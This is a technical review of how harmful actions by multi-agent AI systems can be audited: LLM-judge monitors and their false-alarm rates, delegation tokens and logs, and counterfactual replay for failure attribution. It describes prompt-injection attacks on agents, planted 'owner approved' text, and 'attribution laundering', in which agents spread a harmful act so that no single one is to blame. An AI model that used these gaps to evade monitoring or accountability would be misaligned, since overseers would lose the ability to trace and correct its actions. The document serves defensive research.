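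The ordering agent's gate failed for another reason. Its judge often described the defects in its notes, but the scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a later set of 220 conversations, 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart appeared under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It blocked a conversation only if the agent failed to respond or broke a hard-coded check. The 23 missed defects therefore reflect the firm's use of the judge more than the model's ability to detect defects.

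A judge can also be weak even when its agreement rate is high. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a mechanical check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 logs about whether the evidence supported the agent's answer. Both rejected most answers, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.09. On the policy questions in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, every evaluator scored between 0.595 and 0.672 for weighted agreement with people, below the 0.688 that answering "compliant" every time would have scored. Adding the policy document reduced the strongest judge's score to 0.460.

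Longer logs seem to make judging harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with the majority of three annotators on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether it had followed instructions throughout a long log. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge's score for catching rogue agents early was 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. The judge scored 0.59 when shown the previous five steps and 0.55 when shown every earlier step. But a judge shown only five steps could not tell that an email identifies a customer when combined with one sent a hundred steps earlier.

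### Twenty violations in 100,000 actions

Even a much better judge would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 20 break the rule. A judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant actions:

$$0.95 \times 20 = 19 \qquad\qquad 0.02 \times 99{,}980 \approx 2{,}000$$

Only 19 of about 2,019 flags (0.94%) are correct, so a flag alone is very weak evidence that the agent broke the rule. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 168 hours to review them all. The judge would still be useful for choosing what to review, since it narrows 100,000 actions to about 2,000 and misses one violation.

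For half the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one compliant action in 5,300. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 16,000 compliant test actions with no false alarms. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

A second judge would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Requiring both to flag an action would then leave about 40 false alarms and 18 real violations among the flagged actions. But if both judges misread the same phrases, the second adds little.

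The auditor also can't reliably estimate the number of violations from the number of flags. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the expected false alarms and adjusts for misses. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate would be about 127 violations instead of 20. At 2.1%, it would be negative.

### Restricting the domain until meaning becomes structure

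*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) avoids model judges by limiting what agents can do. A human expert writes an ontology, a formal description of the things, processes and rules in one field. A language model then turns it into agent roles and invariants, which are conditions the system's state must always satisfy. Each agent sees only the part of the state its role needs and can only propose changes. A central program, the meta-agent, works out the state that would result and checks every invariant, then accepts the change, rejects it or refers it to a person. It logs each decision once.

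One of Sterling's examples concerns whether Arizona's public health insurance covers a drug test. A patient who has tested negative for over 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. He has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. The positive result has moved him to a tier that allows only one detailed test every seven days, so the insurance won't pay for the second one. A billing agent using his old tier would have approved the claim, but the meta-agent has both the new tier and the test dates.

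Sterling proves that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, every later state does too, whatever the agents propose. The proof assumes that every change goes through the meta-agent, one at a time, and that each invariant depends only on the recorded state. Sterling relies on the surrounding software to record outside events faithfully. The proof does not show that the invariants express the real policy. A person resolving a referred case may override the invariants, and the guarantee then holds only if that person's changes still satisfy them. Language models wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions, but an independent check would be valuable before anyone relies on the proofs in an audit.

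The design works for billing because the insurer's rules already define "covered" in terms of dates and counts. "Could identify the customer" has no such definition. The firm could store the email's text in the state, but an invariant would still need a fixed procedure for deciding whether the text identifies someone. That procedure could not call a model during the run, because the proof does not allow invariants to use outside answers.

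The design is more promising for leaks between customers. In Sterling's second example, on reporting software vulnerabilities, an agent working with one organisation receives no details about another's vulnerability. An email agent could similarly receive only one customer's data, so it would have no other customer's data to reveal. This restriction applies to every run, so the auditor does not need to compare runs, provided that no shared field or outside tool brings in another customer's data. The agent could still reveal too much about the customer whose data it has.

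### Faithful replacements and tolerable errors

Nobody has established which classes of semantic rule have a faithful structural version. Rules whose terms an institution has already defined, as in the billing example, seem most likely to have one. Rules about what a reader could infer seem least likely, because the facts that decide them lie outside the system. Since SPDR covers only structural rules, a firm could score 100% on it while its most important confidentiality rule remained undecidable.

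The acceptable error rate depends on what follows from a verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that a flag is correct, $L$ the loss avoided by acting on a real violation, and $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without further review makes sense only if

$$pL > (1-p)C$$

With 19 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, $L$ would have to be more than 105 times $C$. Flags this unreliable might justify delaying an email for a few minutes, but hardly a finding that an employee or supplier broke the rules. None of the work discussed here sets a maximum acceptable error rate for an audit verdict.

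Measuring the error rate requires people to agree on the right answer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, annotators agreed on only 65% to 74% of policy judgements, and their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. Narrowing the question may make the labels more consistent by replacing the original rule with one that is easier to judge.

A direct test would use recipients whose background knowledge the researchers control. The researchers would write structural versions of several disclosure rules before seeing any emails, then check which recipients could identify the customer from each email. For each rule, they could report how many identifying emails the structural version allowed and how many harmless ones it blocked, alongside the same figures for a model judge.

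## Enforcement: recording who delegated each action

Even if an auditor establishes that the email gave away too much, the firm still has to find out who was responsible for sending it. A mediation layer reliably records which component made the final call, but often not which people and agents asked for it. Nian and colleagues' third open problem is how to record the whole chain of delegation without requiring every agent framework to use the same event format.

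### One request, three logs

Suppose an employee asks agent A to tell a supplier about a delayed delivery. Agent A passes the job to agent B, which loads a mail skill, follows its instructions and calls an outside mail service. Three logs each cover part of this:

| Log | What it typically shows | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's harness | The employee's request and a task sent to agent B | What B did with the task |
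| Agent B's harness | An incoming task and a call to the mail service | Who was behind the task, and often which skill B used |
| Mail service | A valid request made with the firm's key | Every person and agent behind the key |

An auditor could match the entries by time if agent A sent one task that morning, but would be guessing if A sent fifty in the same minute.

The mail service's log is uninformative because all the firm's agents share one fixed key. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, advise against such keys, partly because they don't convey identity. The IETF's AIMS draft replaced this personal draft in September 2026.

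### How much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues write the responsibility chain of a step $s_i$ as $\rho(s_i)$, ordered from the immediate executor back to the person or system that started the task. For the email, it consists of the mail service, the skill, agent B, agent A and the employee. The recovered chain $\hat\rho(s_i)$ is the longest unbroken part, starting from the executor, that an auditor can reconstruct. *Attribution completeness* (AC) is the share of policy-relevant steps with a fully recovered chain, and *attribution chain depth* (ACD) is the average number of components recovered:

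$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{s_i \in S_{rel} : |\hat\rho(s_i)| = |\rho(s_i)|\}|}{|S_{rel}|}, \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{|S_{rel}|}\sum_{s_i \in S_{rel}} |\hat\rho(s_i)|$$

Take three actions:

| Action | Components in the chain | Components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email | 5 | 2 |
| Query customer records for the employee | 3 | 3 |
| Check the inbox on a schedule | 2 | 2 |

The auditor recovers two of the three chains in full, so AC is 2/3. ACD is (2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 7/3.

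ACD is hard to interpret on its own because longer chains raise it. If another system had three chains of five components and the auditor recovered three from each, its ACD would be 3 but its AC would be 0. The share of all components recovered, which is 7/10 for the first system and 9/15 for the other, would be easier to compare.

Both measures also count only what comes before the first gap. If the mail service, agent B and the employee are in the log but the skill is missing, the recovered depth is 1. If only the mail service and the skill are in the log, the depth is 2, even though the auditor has nobody to question.

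The record also needs the limits of what each component asked the next one to do, as with a skill's permission scope. A log with all five names has an AC of 1 even if agent A asked agent B only to draft an email and agent B sent it.

### Linking entries in different logs

Distributed software often uses trace identifiers to connect log entries. The first service to handle a request assigns it a random identifier, and each later service copies that identifier into its log and into any calls it makes. An auditor can then search all the logs for the identifier. Entries usually also identify the step that triggered them, so the auditor can arrange them in a tree.

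A trace identifier only links events. Any component that has seen the identifier can attach it to an unrelated call, and the identifier's presence doesn't show that anyone permitted the call. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that current tracing tools assume that the same party writes and reads the data and can change the logs.

The Agent Flight Recorder uses a stronger link, the parent-event hash. When agent B takes on a task from agent A, B's log entry includes A's identity, the scope of the authority A passed on, and a hash of the entry in A's log that contains the request. If someone later changes A's entry, the hash no longer matches. If A's log has disappeared, the auditor can at least tell from the hash that B's entry refers to a missing entry.

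Agent B could copy the hash of an entry it had only seen, so the hash does not prove that agent A delegated anything to B. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend a signed delegation token when the agents belong to different organisations. In their test with planted failures, all the results from a search of the delegation field were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those from a text search.

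### Tokens that carry authority

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service. An authorisation server issues the permission as a token, which the software presents with its requests. Under the token exchange standard of 2020, an agent can hand in the employee's token together with its own and receive a new one that names both. If agent A passes the work to agent B, another exchange can produce a token with these contents:

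```
{ "sub": "employee",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-B",
           "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } } }
```

Here "sub" is the subject and "act" is the actor, so agent B is acting for the employee, as agent A did earlier. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the current actor and treat earlier actors as informational. The standard also permits exchanges that leave out the actor. The resulting token looks as if the employee made the call directly, so an auditor can't tell from it that either agent was involved.

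The token doesn't list the skill, because the skill runs with agent B's credentials. To add the skill to the delegation chain, the auditor needs the harness's record of which skills B loaded. The mail gateway would also have to log the token's identifier with each delivery, because a valid token proves only that B was allowed to act for the employee, not that B used the token to send this email.

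Tobin South and colleagues argued in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) that others should be able to verify who authorised an agent to act. They proposed signed tokens with machine-readable policies. Nian and colleagues object that these tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards.

Some systems from 2026 carry authority through several agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent that holds a token can sign a narrower one for another agent. Before allowing a call, the verifier works back from the last token to the first:

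1. It checks the delegating agent's signature on each token.
2. It checks that each token is no broader than its parent was at the time of delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked any token in the chain.
4. It checks the first token's signature against the key of the policy engine.

Separate rules specify which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times.

Requiring every token to still be valid makes sense for a live call, but an auditor needs to know whether the tokens were valid when the agent acted. If the firm revoked agent A's token on Friday, a check on Monday would fail even for an email that A had authority to request on Thursday. The log must therefore preserve the tokens and the result of the revocation check made at the time of the call.

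*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) combines identity, progressively narrower permissions and records of completed work in one chain of tokens. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so five would add 1.7 to 1.9 kilobytes. Verification took less than a millisecond, even with five delegations. In a deployment over MCP, the system added 0.22 milliseconds compared with no authentication.

The system also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash attempted. Only the chained tokens caught attempts to exceed the permitted number of delegations or to evade the audit. Prakash chose the attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often the checks would stop others. Adoption may be the bigger obstacle, since Prakash reports that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found none with authentication.

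| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Nothing about authority; it groups entries that carry the same value | Whether the entries really belong together |
| Parent-event hash | Which earlier entry the later one refers to | Whether the requesting agent delegated the task |
| Token exchange | The server let the current agent act for this person | What the agent did with the token |
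| Chain of delegation tokens | Each agent signed over a limited part of its authority | Which action used that authority, unless the log links them |

### Approving one exact email

A token that lets agent B send email for the employee doesn't show that the employee approved a particular email. If the employee clicked "approve" in a chat window, the agent's own software probably recorded the click. Zhao and colleagues quote the AIMS draft's position that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under the draft, the click must lead to a grant from the authorisation server. In the March case described earlier, an email had a logged confirmation but no grant, which was enough to refute the firm's claim.

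A grant that covers the exact action could work like this:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server the recipient's address and a hash of the attachment.
2. The employee signs in to the server, sees what the agent wants to send and approves it.
3. The server logs the approval and issues a signed grant with the address and the hash.
4. The mail gateway computes the attachment's hash itself and delivers the email only if both values match the grant.

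The agent can no longer change the recipient or the attachment after approval, but the grant in Zhao and colleagues' example does not cover the body of the email. An agent could send the approved document to the approved supplier and add a customer's medical details in the text. To prevent that, the grant would also need a hash of the text, and the employee would then have to approve the email again after every edit, even a corrected typo.

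Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading, so Zhao and colleagues allow one grant to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. An individual IETF draft on operation authorisation adds the option of putting a hash of the employee's original prompt in the token. If someone has kept the prompt, an auditor could compare what the employee asked for with what they approved.

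Exact approvals and delegation chains remain largely separate in this work. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), another draft, assigns them to two companion specifications, while Zhao and colleagues leave chains of agents to future work. A firm would have to combine the two to show that the employee approved this email and how the request reached agent B.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

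Agents are prone to this problem because they often have broad permissions and take requests from many people. For example, a contractor with no access to customer records might ask agent A for a client's address. Agent A passes the question to agent B, which has access. The database checks only B's permission and returns the address. The log shows an authorised query by agent B, and an auditor will find nothing wrong unless the log also shows on whose behalf B acted.

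Tokens whose permissions can only be reduced prevent this, because the contractor's token cannot give agent B access that the contractor lacks. The protection fails if B uses its own database key instead.

### Tying each call to a verified person

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, addresses this problem by connecting every tool call to a message from an identified user. Its hash-chained log came up earlier; the authorisation works as follows:

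1. The user's software computes a tag with the user's secret key over the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use random value and the time.
2. The gateway checks the tag and rejects messages that reuse a random value or fall outside a time window, by default 300 seconds. It then makes the message the session's active one.
3. When the agent calls a tool, its harness must supply the active message's identifier.
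4. The gateway checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments (such as a recipient or file path) are allowed, and whether the user's workspace has exceeded a rate limit.
5. The gateway logs its decision and the reason.

A document containing the claim "the owner has approved this" cannot give the agent the owner's permissions, because it does not change whose message is active.

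Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios based on real agent incidents. Models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call that any model attempted. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because each attack needed a tool reserved for the owner and the gateway treated the caller as someone else. A comparison on nine scenarios is more informative:

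| Design | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with verified users and rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five attacks that got past the rules on arguments, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needs. A gateway that can't identify the requester must either allow the tool for everyone or block it for everyone.

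The zero for delegation tokens is less meaningful. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs instead of running the originals, and acknowledges that a delegation protocol is meant to work alongside a policy engine. Prakash's chained tokens can carry their own policies, so the original system might have blocked some of these attacks.

These tests provide very little evidence about chains of agents. When Kodathala reconstructed an incident in which unsafe behaviour spread from one agent to another, only one of six models attempted the dangerous call, and the gateway blocked it.

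The design also works poorly for delegated tasks. Suppose the employee asks for the supplier email and then, while agent B is still drafting it, asks for a sales summary, which becomes the active message. If agent B's call carries the first message's identifier, the gateway should reject it as out of date. If the harness supplies the new identifier, the log will connect the email to the request for a sales summary. Each delegated task would need its own identifier that stays with it until the work is done.

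Verified identity also does not help when planted text makes the agent misuse the employee's own permissions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it relied on a list of known payees to do this. The same list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

### Chains across different frameworks

Agents that run on different frameworks could link their records without sharing a complete event format. When agent A sends agent B a task, B can hash the message exactly as it arrived, even if B can't interpret A's log. An auditor can later compare that hash with a hash of A's copy. The frameworks would have to agree on only a few fields: who is asking, for whom, within what limits, and which earlier event led to the request. This looks like the most practical answer to Nian and colleagues' question, but nobody appears to have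 measured AC on a chain that crosses several frameworks.

Any component that drops these fields breaks the chain. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies often end one secure connection and open another, so an identity established on the first connection doesn't reach the final service. A signature on the request itself can still reach it if the proxy passes the signature on. Their draft also excludes communication within and between tools from its scope, although they recognise that a tool may be another agent.

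Researchers could run the same five-component task with each framework in each position, including a framework that discards unknown fields. Reporting where each delegation chain broke would be more useful than reporting an average, because it would show which framework needs to change.

### Agents that exist for seconds

An agent may start dozens of others that each finish one small job and shut down. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as that identity exists. If each short-lived agent gets its own, an auditor may later find a valid identifier for an agent that ran for ten seconds months earlier. The firm must therefore also record who started that agent and with what instructions, model and permissions.

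If the agents share their parent's identifier instead, the log takes less storage, but the auditor can't tell which of forty copies sent the email. Rules like those in *AgentCap* don't solve this problem, because they restrict which types of agent may delegate to each other and don't identify the individual agent that acted. None of the work discussed here tests how well auditors can trace a delegation chain when most of its agents no longer exist.

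### Influence without a request

Delegation tokens record requests, but one agent can influence another without asking it for anything. For example, agent C, working for a different employee, might store a note in shared memory saying that this supplier always wants the full customer history. Agent B then reads the note and attaches the history to its email. The tokens from the original employee through agent A to agent B are all valid, but none of them mentions agent C.

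This can happen without an attacker. Nian and colleagues cite work in which an agent with shared memory applied material meant for one user to another user. For such cases, they replace the chain with a graph in which an edge links one component to another if the first's output influenced the second's action. AC would then depend on how much of the relevant part of the graph the auditor recovers, but they don't give a formula. As with the notes a skill leaves in an agent's memory, an auditor can tell from a log that agent B read this note, but not whether B would have attached the history without it.

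## Recovery: finding which of several agents caused an outcome

A complete delegation chain shows who asked whom, but several agents may have contributed to an outcome that none of them would have produced alone. To find out how much each contribution mattered, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which the log does not record.

### Three tests of cause

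Suppose agent A attaches a customer's full history to an email to a supplier. The mail gateway holds the email until one reviewer approves it. Agents B and C both review and approve it. The disclosure therefore happens if A attaches the history and at least one of B and C approves.

Under the but-for test, familiar from law, an action is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. A's action is a but-for cause because there would have been no disclosure without A's attachment. If B had not approved the email, it would still have gone out on C's approval, and vice versa. Neither approval is therefore a but-for cause, although the email needed at least one of them to go out. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents could exploit this through "attribution laundering", which means spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them would change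 nothing.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles some of these cases by letting the investigator hold other events fixed. Suppose only B approved the email, but C was a backup that would have approved it if B had refused. B's approval fails the but-for test, because the email would have been sent anyway. Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, the investigator can hold C's actual inaction fixed and then remove B's approval. The email then stays in the queue, so B's approval was a cause.

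The 2015 version lets the investigator hold events fixed only as they actually happened. In the original example C did approve, so the email would still have been sent without B's approval, and B's approval alone is not a cause. The two approvals together are a cause, because removing both would have stopped the email. Earlier versions also let the investigator suppose that C had refused, which makes each approval a cause by itself.

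Hana Chockler and Halpern used the earlier approach to grade responsibility as $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the action becomes decisive. A's grade is 1 because nothing else needs to change. B and C each get 1/2 because the other reviewer would have had to refuse for their own action to be decisive.

These grades don't add up to 1, so they don't divide the outcome among the agents. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ agents, and let $v(S)$ be 1 if the actions of the agents in $S$ are enough for the harm and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$'s share is

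$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula is easier to follow as a thought experiment. Add the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and note whose action completes the conditions for harm:

| Order | Agent that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
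| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes them in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### Why a share of two-thirds is not a share of blame

The calculation is based only on which combinations of actions produce the harm, not on what each agent knew or was supposed to do. If Agent A attached the history because the employee asked for it, and B approved the email without opening the attachment, most people would blame B more than A, although A's share is four times as large. Liability falls on people and firms, and these shares don't show how to divide it between, say, the employee, the firm and the company that supplied the reviewers.

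The shares also depend on how many agents the auditor counts. If $n$ reviewers all approve, A's share is $n/(n+1)$ and each reviewer's is $1/(n(n+1))$. With ten reviewers, A's share rises to 91% and each reviewer's falls to 0.9%. The reviewers' combined share drops from one third to one eleventh, even though their behavior is no better. An auditor could treat all the reviewers as a single participant, which would give A and the review stage half each, but that choice needs a justification from outside the formula.

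Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. Shah and Kathrotia cite a theoretical limit for teams of people and agents. No rule for assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic accountability requirements at once when a team's combined autonomy exceeds a threshold and its members' interactions form a feedback loop.

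### Finding the step that made a run fail

Most experiments address the narrower question of whether a program can find the one step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system with agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

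Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. If agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$, let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed had the agent acted correctly. The mistake is decisive if $Z(\tau) = 1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the benchmark counts the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the set of decisive mistakes.

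Three experts created the labels by reading the logs and judging which correction would have changed the outcome, without running the corrected versions. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until they agreed. The work took 84 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent (53.5%), and reading one step at a time was best for finding the step (14.2%), so these two widely cited results come from different methods. When GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the task, all three methods found the step in the algorithm-assembled systems less often (13.5% to 16.6%) than random guessing would have (19.1%). An auditor of a disputed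 email usually has no correct version to compare it with either.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs from eleven settings, including customer service and cloud maintenance. Their annotators first marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest one from which the agents never recovered. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89, though this seems to reflect agreement on the type of failure more than on the exact step.

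The AgentRx program drafts checks from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent reports how many versions of a T-shirt are available, one check recounts them from the tool's reply. A language model then receives the log and a list of failed checks, and picks the critical step.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes through a run by linking each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then lists suspicious steps and follows where their information came from and how later steps used it. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings, an assistant overlooked a film in the table, and a later step reported the wrong count. DeFA identified the assistant's misreading as the cause, which matched the experts' label.

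*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also uses a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to the paper, the benchmark's builders created its 12,326 labels by replaying the beginning of a run, injecting one error and letting the run continue.

| Method | Runs | Correct agent | Exact step | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
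| Best of three methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% | Experts' reading of the log |
| DeFA with three models | Who&When | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | Experts' reading of the log |
| DeFA with three models | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 75.3–85.4% | 76.3–80.3% | One planted error per run |
| AgentRx | Customer service | 66.7% | 42.7% | Experts, first unrecovered failure |
| AgentRx | Magentic-One | 71.2% | 36.4% | Experts, first unrecovered failure |
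| AgentRx | Cloud incidents | 82.5% | 82.5% | Experts, first unrecovered failure |

DeFA had the highest exact-step accuracy of the eight methods that Deng and colleagues compared, but accuracy depends more on the benchmark than on the method. When they simply read the whole log, the same three models found the exact step in 15% to 18% of Who&When runs and 68% to 72% of Who&When Pro runs. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the Who&When Pro runs seem to be shorter. DeFA's 80% result is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a real dispute.

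The AgentRx step figures are the best of several configurations for each setting, and the same judge without any of the additions scored 29.9%, 32.6% and 80.2%. The cloud incidents had a median length of only three steps, and the best configuration for them gave the judge only a checklist of failure types, without the failed checks.

Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the exact step in 17.2% of Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps. Across the whole benchmark, DeFA's final list of candidates omitted the labelled step in about one run in six, so the model could not choose it.

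For debugging, an approximate answer may be enough. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, DeFA scores 69% to 72%, compared with 61% to 73% for reading the whole log. But in an audit, being off by one step may mean blaming a different agent.

### Runs without a single decisive step

Many runs contain more than one failure. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of those runs had at least two. The two benchmarks label one of the runs differently. Who&When marks an early failure, but the agents recovered from it by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues mark a later step, where an agent invented a file path.

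Both labels could be right under their own definitions, since correcting the early failure might have prevented the later one. The choice of definition could determine who gets the blame in an audit. In the email case, the earliest correctable mistake might be a drafting error, while the failure nobody recovered from might be a reviewer's approval.

When agents are redundant, there may be no decisive mistake. Suppose A was entitled to attach the history, so the two approvals were the only mistakes. Correcting either one leaves the other in place, so the outcome doesn't change and $C(\tau)$ is empty. The definition in Who&When has later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which avoids this only if correcting B's approval also corrects C's later one. B's approval would then be decisive simply because it came first.

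Other failures don't fit the idea of a decisive step either. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats unresolved loops separately from errors that pass from one step to the next. If two agents keep returning a draft to each other until a deadline passes, each return may have been reasonable. *GraphTracer* (2025) argues that looking for the earliest correctable step confuses where a failure appears with where it began. An agent that combines several sources may produce the first visibly wrong statement because one of those sources was wrong.

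People also find it hard to agree on where such errors start. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on code patches that passed their tests but contained security flaws. The flaws rarely started in the step that edited the code, and judges agreed more on the type of origin than on the exact turn where the flaw started.

### Running the alternative

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They demonstrate the problem with ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a reply from an outside service. This does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way by design. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval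 from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with no difference between the routes.

Counterfactual replay tests the alternative directly:

1. The investigator restores the agents and their environment to the moment before the disputed action.
2. The agents continue unchanged, many times over, to show how often the harm occurs anyway.
3. The investigator restores the same moment, changes or removes the action, and lets the agents continue equally often.
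4. The difference between the two shares of harmful runs is the estimated effect of the action.

Replay needs many runs because model output varies. Suppose the disclosure occurs in 18 of 20 unchanged replays and in 9 of 20 replays with B's approval removed. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.70. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 130 replays of each version.

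Treating one successful rerun as proof is risky for the same reason. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several corrections for a step, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if any rerun succeeds. If the agents would succeed by luck in 20% of reruns, five attempts would implicate an irrelevant step 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this by measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and it uses Shapley values to estimate how steps interact. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the method was validated only on two artificial causal models.

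Running the alternative can be worthwhile even when nobody can test every step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when they started each time from a fresh copy of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the code left by their earlier fixes. Because the researchers changed the inherited code themselves, they could attribute 48% of the later failures to it.

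### How a replay can go wrong

A replay may start from the wrong state even if every saved file is identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number stream that determined when tools failed. When the researchers also restored that position, all 24 runs matched.

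Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, and the final scores did not change, so an investigator who compared only the copies or the scores would have missed the differences from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to measure how closely an unedited replay matches the original run, and they found no existing method that reports this. Their experiment does not show how much such differences would affect a real model's decisions.

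Outside services also make replay harder, because a supplier's website may have changed since the email, or the company that hosts the model may have replaced it. Sardianos and colleagues propose saving the model version, the random seed, the sampling settings and every tool response, so that a replay can use the old responses without sending anything. But if removing B's approval leads A to ask a new question, there is no saved response, and the investigator has to query today's service or invent an answer. Sardianos and colleagues accept that the effect may be impossible to estimate for models behind a commercial interface that may change without notice.

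An investigator can also create an impossible situation by editing only the agents' conversation history. Suppose an agent wrongly marked a customer as a supplier's employee in the database. If the investigator deletes the mistake from the conversation but not from the database, the agents continue with a record that nothing in their history explains. To measure the mistake's full effect, the investigator has to restore a state from before the database changed or correct both the conversation and the database.

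### HANSARD's graded findings

HANSARD, the architecture by Sardianos and colleagues whose numbered channels came up earlier, limits what an investigator may claim to what the evidence supports. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account of the log | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | A protected log from one witness, with proof that the monitored channels are complete | What the record contains |
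| E2 | E1, plus replays with stated uncertainty | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation was behind it |

By this standard, an answer from DeFA or AgentRx is a hypothesis, because both only interpret the log. The firm has to prepare for the higher tiers before the incident, since a finding cannot reach E2 without saved model settings and tool responses.

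To test for a cause, HANSARD compares the probability of harm $\varphi$ with and without an event or agent $X$, while holding a set of other events $W$ as they actually happened:

$$v_W(X) = P_W(\varphi) - P_W(\varphi \mid X \text{ removed})$$

$X$ counts as a cause if, for some $W$, the lower end of the 95% interval is above a declared threshold. The investigator also declares the maximum size of $W$ searched, because finding nothing up to that size does not rule out any agent as a cause.

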